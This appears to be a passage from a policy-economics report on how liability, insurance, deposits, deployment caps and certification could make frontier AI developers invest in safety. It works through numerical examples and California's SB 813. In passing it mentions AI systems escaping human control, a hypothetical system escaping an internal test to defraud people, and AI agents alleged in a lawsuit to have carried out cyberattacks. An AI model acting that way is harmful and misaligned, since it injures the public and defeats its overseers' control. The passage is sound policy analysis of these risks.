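Insurers could also be wrong, or careless themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm when insurers' efforts to avoid claims outweigh moral hazard, the tendency of customers to be less careful when someone else pays for their accidents. To avoid claims, an insurer can inspect its customers, charge riskier ones more, leave part of each loss with them, refuse cover, or pay for safety research.

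Trout finds the most room for improvement in preventing catastrophes that harm people other than a company's customers, because the market gives the company little reason to prevent them. Frontier AI poses this kind of risk. The industry also underinvests in safety research because rivals can use the results. In addition, its young companies tend to be overconfident.

It is less certain that insurers would do the work. Some have underpriced policies to win customers, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for a few large developers, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, to cover the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. Such an insurer is unlikely to arise without a legal mandate, which should also bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries. A single insurer would have no competitor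 to undercut, but developers that own their insurer might agree to go easy on one another. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although the company didn't fund the research.

Liability is also limited by the supply of insurance. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) describes failures so large that no victim, deployer or insurer could absorb them. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to provide the missing coverage. Investors in these bonds receive interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they demanded more interest from riskier developers, the bonds would reward safety as a well-priced insurance premium does. But investors would have to price a disaster that has never happened, with less access to the developer than an insurer might have.

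### Making other developers pay

Another remedy is to collect damages from more than one company. The Future of Life Institute's model bill on catastrophic harm, separate from its product liability bill, would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers strictly liable, settling the legal doubt about whether strict liability applies. As in the product liability bill, liability would be joint, in this case among all the developers in the chain that produced the model. This helps when a small company has adapted a large company's model, but not when all the developers together can't pay the damages. Also, as a developer's assets shrink, strict liability stops giving it enough reason to run the safety programme sooner than other liability rules do.

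Under Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal, summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), if one frontier developer couldn't pay in full for a catastrophe, the others would have to cover the rest. Friedman models this "shared residual liability" on the associations through which US insurers pay a failed insurer's customers.

Suppose the developer with assets of 500 has four rivals that can pay the remaining 4,500 between them. Its own exposure hasn't changed, so it still skips the safety programme and deploys at a scale of 0.9. But its rivals now expect to pay 81. If it adopted the programme, they would expect to pay only about 26, even after it expanded to a scale of 0.97. The rivals would therefore gain by paying the programme's cost of 8 themselves, or by pressing the developer to pay it.

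The rivals need a way to act on this interest, but each would prefer the other three to pay for the inspection. A developer may refuse to show its methods to competitors, and competition law may stop them from jointly deciding what it can release. Careful developers would also owe money for a careless one they couldn't control. If the group could inspect its members and charge them according to risk, it would work much like Trout's mutual insurer.

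#### Nuclear liability in the United States

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, partly to attract companies into nuclear power by limiting their liability. The Act originally backed private insurance with a government indemnity. Amendments in 1975 required the owners of all US power reactors to contribute after a serious accident. Since 2024, each nuclear site has had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, owners must pay up to about $158 million for each reactor they own, in instalments of no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, including a surcharge for legal costs. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

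The American fund's $16 billion is small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. Japan's government has put the total cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, although this includes dismantling the plant, which the American fund wouldn't pay for. In the running example, the fund would cover about 0.3% of the damage.

The shared layer also does little to reward an operator's care, because each reactor owes the same amount whoever caused the accident, but it does give operators a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also licenses and inspects every reactor, so the industry's safety record can't show what liability would have achieved alone.

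Frontier AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Raising even $1 trillion from five developers would require $200 billion from each, more than a thousand times the maximum contribution for one reactor.

### Harm that victims can't prove or won't sue over

Even a richer developer pays nothing if victims can't show what caused their losses. Under negligence, they must prove that both the model and the developer's carelessness caused the injury. Suppose a developer skipped a safety test and its model then gave someone dangerous advice. The victim would have to show that the test would have revealed the fault and led the developer to fix it or delay the release. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that this is very hard when nobody can trace the model's workings, and that strict liability is better because it removes this step.

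Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the causation requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. If a company failed to warn of a danger, for example, courts may presume that the victim would have followed the warning. In litigation over DES, a drug with many manufacturers, victims who couldn't identify the maker of their pills could recover from the companies according to each one's market share. Judges are also more lenient about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. Ramakrishnan speculates that they might be stricter if carelessness no longer mattered.

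These doctrines help less after a cyberattack in which the victim doesn't know AI was involved. The difficulty of proof can even encourage developers to release models in a more dangerous way. A developer that hosts its model keeps logs that may link it to an attack, while one that publishes the weights has no such logs. Suppose publication doubles the expected harm from 30*q* to 60*q*, but reduces the share of harm that victims can trace to the developer from 80% to 20%. A strictly liable developer's expected payment then falls from 24*q* to 12*q*. A negligence rule provides some protection, because a jury might find that publishing the weights was itself careless.

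Courts could make up for missed cases by multiplying damages in the cases that victims prove. If victims can trace a quarter of the harm, quadruple damages restore the developer's incentive to prevent it. This works for frequent small harms but not for very large ones, because a developer that can't pay the original damages can't pay a multiple of them either.

Harm can also be large in total and small for each person. If a model's failure costs 100 million people $50 each, the total is $5 billion, but hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50. A class action can combine the claims if they are similar enough, but it can't recover losses that the law doesn't compensate. Negligence law, for example, usually excludes purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales during a distant blackout.

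Ramakrishnan would let victims recover for financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer, for example by committing fraud. Courts have been wary of such extensions because the number of claims could be almost unlimited. The change would also do little for a shop that lost power because criminals used a model to cut it, since the criminals would be the wrongdoers. And when the damages from a catastrophe exceed the developer's assets, allowing more kinds of claim only divides the same money among more victims.

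### Catastrophes after which no court could collect

If a catastrophe killed most people or destroyed the legal system, no court could make the developer pay. Liability for the catastrophe would therefore give even a very rich developer no incentive to prevent it. Remedies for this problem charge the developer for something that happens before the catastrophe.

#### Punitive damages for warning accidents

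Weil proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of much larger ones. Suppose in the running example that accidents costing $10 million share a cause with the catastrophe and are 1,000 times as common. At full scale, the model would cause about 20 of them without the safety programme and six with it. A developer with assets of 500 would leave 4,500 of the catastrophe's harm uncompensated. Dividing that by 1,000 gives punitive damages of 4.5, or $4.5 billion, for each small accident. The developer then expects to pay 100*q* without the programme and 30*q* with it, including what it would lose in the catastrophe itself. It therefore spends the 8 on the programme and chooses a scale of 0.7.

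The calculation depends on how common the warnings are. If they were only five times as common as the catastrophe, each would have to cost the developer 900, more than it has. If the catastrophe came without warning, a court would have nothing to charge the developer for beforehand. A court would also have to estimate the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened.

American law also limits punitive damages. Courts reserve them for outrageous conduct, such as reckless indifference to others. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional, and an award of $4.5 billion would be 450 times compensation of $10 million.

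A developer might also prevent the warnings without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose a filter that costs 2 stops the small accidents but leaves the larger risk unchanged. The developer earns 38.5 with the filter and 16.5 with the real safety programme, so it buys the filter. Welfare is then −42.5, slightly worse than without punitive damages.

Chen and Hua find a similar limit in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which studies products such as self-driving cars. The AI in these products can cause ordinary accidents and also carries a risk of harm so large that full liability is impractical. Making producers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can stop them from giving the AI too much autonomy. This can raise welfare even if it reduces research spending. When research lowers the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can produce the right levels of both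 autonomy and research.

The result changes when research can target the extreme risk alone. Damages for ordinary accidents don't reward that research, because it doesn't prevent ordinary accidents. In that case no liability rule is fully efficient, and Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better. Weil's proposal is therefore most useful where the measures that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

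#### Money posted before release

A regulator could instead require a deposit from a developer before release and keep it if the developer broke a safety condition. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) calculates how large the deposit should be when two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the mental work people can. The winner takes the whole prize *V* after paying a cost *I*. The AGI is safe with probability *π*. If it is unsafe, each rival suffers a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it.

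Because the loss is the same for the leader and the follower, it doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A rival deploys once *V* reaches *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. Society should wait until *V* reaches [*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*. If the leader loses a deposit *P* when the AGI is unsafe, it waits until

V = [I + (1 − π)P]/π.

The two thresholds match when *P* equals 2*D*, the combined loss of both rivals.

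Suppose *I* is 10, *π* is 0.9 and *D* is 100. A rival deploys once the value reaches 11.1 without a deposit, 22.2 with a deposit of 100, and 33.3 with a deposit of 200. The threshold of 33.3 is best for society. In Tan's "suicide region", between 11.1 and 22.2, the leader expects a net loss but deploys because following would be even worse.

Tan accepts that no company or government could post twice the cost of global ruin. The deposit is more practical for severe disasters that society would survive, and even a smaller deposit raises the threshold. Tan also argues that deterring unsafe deployment reduces the risk of extinction, because the same failure could cause both survivable and unsurvivable disasters.

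The formula is for a deposit that the developer loses only if the AGI is unsafe. Under the rule Tan proposes, the developer loses the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because that loss is certain, the deposit needs to be only 2(1 − *π*)*D* to have the same effect, or 20 instead of 200 in the example. That is much more affordable, but the result then depends on the certifier. A developer with a certificate gets its money back, so the deposit gives it no reason to reduce any danger the certifier missed.

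Large deposits are also expensive to hold. If tying up money costs 1% a year more than the money earns, a deposit of 5,000 costs 50 a year, which is as much as the model in the running example could ever earn. A deposit of 1,000 costs 10 a year. The model would still be profitable, but one year's cost would use up most of the 13.6 of welfare that the developer's deployment produces.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) suggests a different trigger for penalties. Developers would file plans with a public authority stating which warning signs would make them act and what they would do. A developer that saw one of these signs and didn't act would forfeit a bond. The authority could check this without waiting for a disaster or estimating its probability. But a developer could protect its bond by choosing warning signs that are unlikely to appear, so the authority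 would have to review the plans.

### Whether liability discourages the search for risks

Most of these remedies depend on someone discovering how dangerous a model is. Ramakrishnan argues that liability can hinder that discovery, which makes liability alone "in certain respects perverse" as well as inadequate.

Ramakrishnan argues that a company's safety research can become evidence against it. Test results can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and can show that the company knew about the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A company may therefore prefer not to look for dangers, or not to record or publish what it finds. Makers of chemicals and cars face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products and report dangers. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

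He thinks ignorance is especially harmful in AI. Most of the expertise and the newest models are inside a few companies, so society relies on those companies to discover the risks. Some of the worst possibilities, such as systems that escape human control or help to make biological weapons, are still poorly understood. If learning about these dangers is the most urgent task, a law that discourages learning hinders the work society most needs.

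Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability wouldn't solve the problem. Plaintiffs would no longer have to prove carelessness, but evidence of causation would become more damaging because causation would be enough to make the developer pay. Evidence of recklessness could still lead to punitive damages.

The best reply is that a developer that pays for harm also gains from knowing how to prevent it. Suppose the developer in the running example can pay in full but must study the risk before it can design its safety programme. Without the study, victims can prove causation in 30% of cases, and the developer earns 24.5. If the study's records raised that share to 60%, the developer would earn 25.6 with the study, because the programme prevents so much harm. If the records raised the share to 80%, the developer would earn only 20.9 with the study, so it would skip the study, and welfare would be −24.5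 instead of 16.3.

Even in that case, liability does better than no liability if the developer cares only about profit. Without liability, such a developer would neither study the risk nor limit its scale, and welfare would be −50. Liability does worse only if the developer would otherwise have studied the risk and adopted the programme for other reasons, such as its reputation or the convictions of its staff, in which case welfare would have been 12. Ramakrishnan does not measure how much voluntary safety research liability would discourage in AI.

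Lawsuits also reveal information. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after talking to ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. A court can also treat a failure to test as careless, or hold missing records against a developer. These defenses of liability are strongest for harms that have already produced victims and weaker for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

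Ramakrishnan also warns that after a first disaster, a developer that expects to lose everything in court may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it, since it has little more to lose. In the running example, the developer would skip the safety programme and deploy at full scale, as if it had no assets.

Legislatures could reduce these problems by adding damages when a developer failed to look for a harm, hid it, or didn't employ independent auditors. Extra damages mean little to a company that is already bankrupt, so Ramakrishnan also suggests making its executives and directors personally liable after a catastrophe if they hadn't hired independent investigators. They couldn't pay for the catastrophe either, but they could lose their own fortunes, and they can avoid this liability by hiring investigators beforehand.

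He doubts that such changes would be enough and wants independent bodies with the legal power to check developers' safety work before harm occurs. In 2024, he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared. He now writes that they are emerging.

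## Whether caps and liability must be combined

The independent bodies that Ramakrishnan wants would work alongside the courts, and a deployment cap could too. The law needs both a cap and liability because each corrects only one of a developer's decisions about how widely to deploy and how much to spend on safety. A fixed cap controls the scale of deployment but gives the developer no reason to spend on safety. Liability gives it that reason, but a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe still deploys too widely.

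The running example confirms this for a developer with assets of 1,000 under strict liability. With only a cap of 0.7, the developer skips the safety programme and welfare is −24.5. With only liability, it spends 8 on the programme but deploys at a scale of 0.94, and welfare is 13.6. With both, the programme saves the developer 9.8 in expected damages, more than the 8 it costs, so the developer runs it. The cap limits deployment to 0.7, and welfare is 16.5, the social optimum.

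However, the argument is not true in general. A single instrument is sometimes enough, and for some developers, combining caps with liability works much worse than liability alone.

### When one instrument is enough

A conditional cap reaches 16.5 without the courts, whatever the developer's assets, if the regulator can verify the safety programme and will refuse a permit without it.

Strict liability alone achieves welfare of 16.5 if the developer can pay the full 5,000, expects victims to win their cases and judges the risk correctly. Adding a cap of 0.7 then changes nothing, and a tighter cap lowers welfare, for example to 14.5 at a cap of 0.5.

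The same solvent developer does need a cap under negligence, because it would otherwise expand to full scale. A cap of 0.7 raises welfare from 12 to 16.5. The claim that the law needs both caps and liability therefore fits negligence best, which is the rule that already applies to frontier developers in the United States.

A cap adds nothing to liability when something else already limits scale, for example when a developer with market power stops at a scale of 0.5 to keep its price high. It also adds nothing when one copy of the model is enough to cause the harm.

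### When a cap undoes liability

A fixed cap can discourage safety spending under strict liability too, because the safety programme saves the developer less when deployment is smaller. The programme cuts the probability of a catastrophe by 1.4 percentage points times the scale of deployment. While the cap binds, a developer therefore spends the 8 on the programme only if its assets multiplied by the cap exceed about 571.

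With assets of 1,000, the cap must therefore be at least 8/14, or about 0.57. At a cap of 0.5, the programme would save the developer only 7, so the developer drops it and welfare falls to −12.5. The condition is easier to meet under negligence because a careful developer owes nothing, so assets times the cap need only exceed 400.

| Developer's assets | Welfare under strict liability alone | Strict liability and a cap of 0.7 | Strict liability and a cap of 0.5 | Negligence and a cap of 0.7 |
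|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 14.5 | 16.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.6 | 16.5 | −12.5 | 16.5 |
| 700 | 13.2 | −24.5 | −12.5 | 16.5 |
| 500 | −40.5 | −24.5 | −12.5 | −24.5 |

Strict liability alone gets the developer with assets of 700 to spend the 8 on safety, but adding a cap at what looks like the right scale removes its reason to do so. With assets of 500, no level of cap restores safety spending under strict liability. The cap only limits the damage, and the best cap is zero. Negligence without a cap gets this developer to spend the 8, for a welfare of 12, but a cap of 0.7 again removes its reason to do so. A cap of 0.85 would preserve the safety spending and raise welfare to 15.4.

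Assets matter only to the extent that victims can reach them. If victims of the developer with assets of 1,000 succeed in 80% of cases, its exposure is 800, and under a cap of 0.7 the programme saves it 7.84, just short of 8. Liability alone gives welfare of 13.3, and adding the cap lowers it to −24.5.

A regulator that isn't sure of a developer's exposure has some reason to choose a looser cap. With a cap of 0.8, the developer takes the safety measures at an exposure of about 714, instead of the 816 required with a cap of 0.7, and welfare is then 16, only 0.5 below the optimum. But if exposure is too low for the developer to take the measures under either cap, welfare is 7.5 lower under the looser one. The regulator can avoid having to guess the exposure by requiring developers to hold enough assets or insurance, or by checking the safety programme directly.

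### The theory of joint use

Economists developed the theory of joint use for safety standards, not for limits on scale. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, considers companies that differ in *h*, the harm they would do in an accident. Each company knows its own *h*, while the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies. As before, society wants each company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A company with assets *y* that faces a lawsuit in a fraction *f* of cases instead minimises

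x + p(x) f min(h, y).

A company facing liability takes too little care if *f* is below 1 or if its assets, *y*, are less than the harm it could do, *h*. But a company that could do more harm still takes more care, up to the limit of its assets. A regulator doesn't know each company's *h*, so it sets one standard to suit the average company. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lax for the most dangerous.

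When a safety standard and liability both apply, every company meets the standard, and the more dangerous ones may exceed it because they fear being sued. The regulator can therefore lower the standard, which saves the safest companies some unnecessary expense. In Shavell's numerical example, harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care.

| Assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that the standard constrains |
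|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All |

In the last row, liability adds nothing because no company does more than the standard requires. Using both is best when liability is somewhat weak. If liability is very weak, regulation alone works just as well, and if companies can always pay damages and are always sued, liability alone is best.

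The developer with assets of 500 would pay at most a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, so liability is weaker for it than for most companies in the last row. For the largest harms, Shavell's reasoning therefore supports a regulatory standard more than it supports combining one with liability.

It also doesn't carry over directly to caps. A safety standard and liability both affect how much care a company takes, so the company meets whichever requires more, and adding a standard never leads it to spend less. A cap limits scale, which can make it unprofitable to take the care that liability would have induced. If the law simply required the safety programme, the developer with 500 would deploy at 0.97 and welfare would be 12.9. Adding a cap of 0.7 would then raise welfare to 16.5. The combination that works for this developer is a safety standard with a cap, and liability is unnecessary.

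Shavell extends the model to a regulator that knows something about the risk that companies don't, and that it can't easily explain to them. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of suit, the best standard alongside liability is $81 if the regulator knows the risk is higher than companies expect, and $70 if the companies' estimate is right. If the risk is lower than they expect, the best standard is zero, because they already take more care than necessary. For frontier AI, classified tests of cyber capabilities could give a government this kind of knowledge.

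#### Unclear law, unequal wealth and mixed prices

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's 1990 article on liability and safety regulation examines a different weakness of liability, that companies can't be sure how much care a court will demand. Under a negligence rule, this uncertainty can lead them to take too little care. A regulatory standard can correct this, and the best standard may be lower than it would be without liability.

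In the running example, a developer with assets of 1,000 knows that spending 8 on the programme would satisfy any court, but isn't sure a court would find it careless if it didn't. Without a cap, it spends the 8 if it thinks the chance of being found careless is above about 42%. Under a cap of 0.7, that chance has to be above about 57%, so the law must be clearer to get the developer to spend. A regulation that made the programme a minimum requirement would help, since US courts treat a breach of safety law as strong evidence of carelessness.

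*On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Schmitz, 2000) shows that differences in wealth between companies can justify combining liability with a safety standard. The standard makes poorer companies take a minimum of care, while liability gives richer ones a reason to do more. Caps fit this pattern badly because, under strict liability, the best cap is about 0.82 for the developer with wealth of 700 but 0.7 for the one with 1,000, so the regulator would have to let the poorer developer deploy more widely. Few regulators could defend that in public, and requiring the poorer developer to insure itself first would be easier to explain.

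In *Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976), Roberts and Spence propose limiting pollution with permits, paying companies a subsidy for permits they don't use, and charging them for any pollution beyond their permits. This mixture does at least as well as a pure limit or a pure tax, because each is a special case of it.

The earlier comparison of caps and taxes shows how much combining them can help. When expected harm is 100*q*² and willingness to pay turns out 10 higher or lower than expected, the best cap loses 0.17 of welfare and the best constant tax loses 0.67. A limit of one-third, with a subsidy of 60 per unused unit and a charge of 73 per excess unit, loses almost none.

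Liability could in principle replace the subsidy by making a developer with a less valuable model stop before it reaches the cap, but only if the developer faces most of the harm. If customers' willingness to pay were 10 lower than expected, the best scale with the safety programme would be 0.6. Strict liability would pull the developer below a cap of 0.7 only if it could pay more than about 3,300 of the 5,000 in harm. A developer with 1,000 would be limited only by the cap.

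#### Models of AI developers

Two recent models of AI developers include charges that resemble liability, but neither includes a cap on deployed scale. Tsoy considers fines for accidents together with a safety requirement for the products that businesses build on a model. In this analysis, the requirement never lowers the model provider's own safety investment, and can raise it. Tsoy also finds that the businesses may be willing, as a group, to pay the provider to invest more in safety, but have no way to arrange this together. A safety requirement can partly substitute for such an agreement.

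Tan's model of two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence can be stretched to include a cap, because the full version lets the follower keep a share *S* of the prize. If the leader loses a deposit *P* when its system is unsafe, it waits until the prize reaches

V = [I + (1 − π)P] / [π(1 − 2S)],

where *I* is the cost of deploying and *π* the probability that the system is safe. Suppose a cap on the leader leaves a fifth of the prize to its rival. With the earlier figures, where *I* is 10, *π* is 0.9 and each rival would lose 100 in a disaster, the leader deploys at a prize of 18.5 with the cap alone. The best threshold for society is 33.3. Reaching it takes a deposit of 200 without the cap and 80 with it.

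Here the two instruments reinforce each other, because a cap makes winning the race less valuable, so less liability is needed to discourage racing. Tan doesn't report this result, which comes from extending Tan's formula. The calculation assumes that the rival serves exactly the customers the leader has to turn away. It also leaves out safety spending, the decision on which a cap and liability can have opposing effects.

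### Whether compliance should protect a developer from suit

A legislature that uses both regulation and liability has to decide how courts should treat a developer that followed the rules. Compliance could be a complete defence. It could create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could rebut. Or it could have no effect on the developer's liability.

The choice matters when a regulator can't check everything that makes a model safer. In the earlier version of the safety programme, the developer spends 5 on documented tests and 3 on staff who monitor closely for misuse. The tests alone lower expected harm to 60*q*, and adding monitoring lowers it to 30*q*. Suppose a certificate covers only the tests, the developer has assets of 1,000, and a cap holds scale at 0.7.

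| Effect of the certificate | Expected damages with tests only | Expected damages with tests and monitoring | Safety spending | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 0 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Presumption that victims rebut in 25% of cases of poor monitoring | 2.1 | 0 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Presumption that victims rebut in 50% of such cases | 4.2 | 0 | 8 | 16.5 |
| No defence, strict liability | 8.4 | 4.2 | 8 | 16.5 |

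A complete defence gives the developer no reason to do more than the certifier checks. A presumption does give it a reason, provided that victims can prove poor monitoring in more than about 36% of cases. For a developer that could pay the full 5,000, that threshold falls to about 7%. A presumption is therefore a reasonable compromise for companies that could pay for a catastrophe, but a doubtful one for companies that would be bankrupted by it.

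A complete defence gives a developer a strong reason to seek a certificate where the law doesn't require one, and removes the fear that an honest audit will become evidence in court. It makes most sense where the certifier can see nearly everything that matters, which nobody can yet claim for frontier models.

#### Ball's certificates

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for such a defence. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and a certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

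A developer would lose the immunity for reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour. It would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if a system escaped from an internal test and defrauded people. If the commission revoked a private body's licence for negligence, every developer certified by that body would lose its protection at once. Ball intends this rule to stop developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. The rule also gives developers a reason to watch one another, as shared liability would, but a commission might hesitate to strip careful companies of their protection because another was careless.

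Ball mainly argues that AI is a platform technology like the telephone or electricity. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks that making a developer pay for everything people do with machine intelligence would amount to making it pay for the harms of civilisation. Courts would also set the first safety standards through whichever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs would sue the richest company in the chain, whether or not it was most at fault.

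The comparison with phone companies is weaker than it looks. A phone company can't easily tell a fraudulent call from an honest one, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can screen the model's answers. Ball acknowledges that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. Their immunity came with mandatory regulation, while Ball's certificates are voluntary.

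Ball also complains that only about half of what defendants pay in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. This is a serious objection to tort law as a way of compensating people, but it matters less for deterrence, which depends on what the developer pays, regardless of who receives it.

Ball thinks limiting computing power within the domestic economy makes no sense, so a certified developer would face no cap and no liability for misuse. In the running example, if the certificate covered the whole safety programme, the developer would deploy fully and welfare would be 12. If it covered only the tests, welfare would be −15.

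In one of Ball's softer versions, the immunity covers only incidents below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above the threshold, the developer gets either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. This would suit the example much better, because the developer would avoid lawsuits over everyday misuse but still face liability for the catastrophe. Ball expects weaker protection to deter some developers from joining, but that objection doesn't apply if the law makes certification compulsory.

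#### California's SB 813

California considered SB 813, a bill much like Ball's, and then removed its immunity. The March 2025 version would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. This defence was broader than Ball's immunity because even a grossly negligent developer could have used it.

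*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for the California Senate Judiciary Committee, objected that immunity relieves a company of the need to act carefully and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. It also noted that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The attorney general would have had no power to modify a certifier's plan, and the certifiers would have audited their own independence. The California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which rarely agree on liability bills, both opposed the bill.

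Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different law on 9 September 2026. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet one of the law's standards doesn't by itself make a developer liable.

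This is weaker than a presumption, and its practical effect is uncertain. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reads the clause as a hint that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the wording leaves open which side an audit should help. A developer that passed an audit will cite it as evidence of care, and a victim will cite one that warned of a danger the developer ignored. The risk of creating evidence for victims could discourage developers from commissioning voluntary audits. Ramakrishnan fears a similar effect on safety research. A separate California law, AB 316, stops developers from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025*.

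SB 813 therefore leaves liability unchanged, adds a voluntary source of evidence, and sets no limit on scale. On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to publish its criteria by 1 May 2027, eight months before the law required, and asked for expert advice on stronger measures.

The resulting report, published on 16 November, recommends mandatory safety standards and ongoing testing by licensed auditors, who would give the state their unredacted findings. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, they could order a developer to shut down a model immediately, and the developer could challenge the order in court. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* notes that the recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts.

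They also include a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Such a cap would limit a developer's internal research, not its sales to customers. A legislature that adopted the whole package would combine compulsory standards with liability, as Shavell's model recommends, but would still let the developer choose the scale of deployment except in an emergency.

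The value of compulsory audits depends on the auditors' independence. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggested having state officials assign auditors to developers. Independence matters more if an audit protects a developer in court, because a lenient auditor would then weaken both regulation and liability.

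#### Aguirre's division of labour

Aguirre would use computing ceilings and liability for different dangers. The ceilings would prohibit the most powerful systems, because no later payment could make up for losing control of one. Below the ceilings, he would impose strict liability on systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous, and would let victims collect in full from any responsible company. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that use much less computing than the ceilings allow, would stay under ordinary fault-based rules.

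This avoids relying on lawsuits after a catastrophe that would destroy the courts. But the ceilings don't limit a developer's total deployment, so below them liability would have to control both safety spending and scale. In the running example, the result for a developer with assets of 1,000 is 13.6, the same as under strict liability alone.

The exemption for smaller systems gives developers a reason to stay small, which is partly Aguirre's aim. A similar exemption based on deployed scale could lower welfare. Suppose deployments up to a scale of 0.3 faced only negligence liability. A developer able to pay the full 5,000 would earn 17.5 at that scale, compared with 16.5 at a scale of 0.7 under strict liability. It would therefore reduce its deployment to 0.3, and welfare would fall from 16.5 to 8.5.

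### Liability first or regulation first

A legislature with limited time may have to choose whether to set up caps or liability rules first. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares liability with regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company can pay for the harm, whether victims will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability rests mainly on knowledge and administrative costs. A developer knows its model better than an agency does, and liability lets it act on that knowledge without explaining it to anyone. An agency has to inspect careful and careless companies alike, while a court acts only after someone suffers harm. Even Ball, who wants to limit liability, grants that judges can adapt the law case by case as real harms appear, which is often better than legislating against imagined ones.

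Governments can also sue after harm occurs, without waiting for private victims to do so. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks that its agents had carried out, and he didn't need a new licensing agency to do it. Cases like this work best when the company survives the harm and investigators can trace it, as they could here.

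Using liability instead of regulation saves less in running costs for frontier AI than for most industries. Shavell's example of a risk that suits liability is a person chopping down a tree near a neighbour's garage. No agency could inspect every such tree. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and one inspection can cover a model with hundreds of millions of users.

A catastrophe from a frontier model could bankrupt the developer and be hard to trace, so the points about payment and lawsuits favour regulation. Shavell's examples of such risks include nuclear accidents and carcinogens.

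Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for regulation of this kind in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes him comparing frontier models to aircraft and calling for the government to block or reverse the release of any that fail high safety standards. Outside experts would test models above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. An established developer like Anthropic may gain from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet, but its releases would also be among the first the government could stop.

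Tests like these would determine whether a developer may release a model, but not how widely it may deploy a model that passes. If the remaining harm grows with use, a developer that can't pay for a catastrophe will still deploy too widely. A regulator that already has the test results is well placed to set a cap too. The cap can't remove the developer's reason to do safety work, because the regulator checks that work directly.

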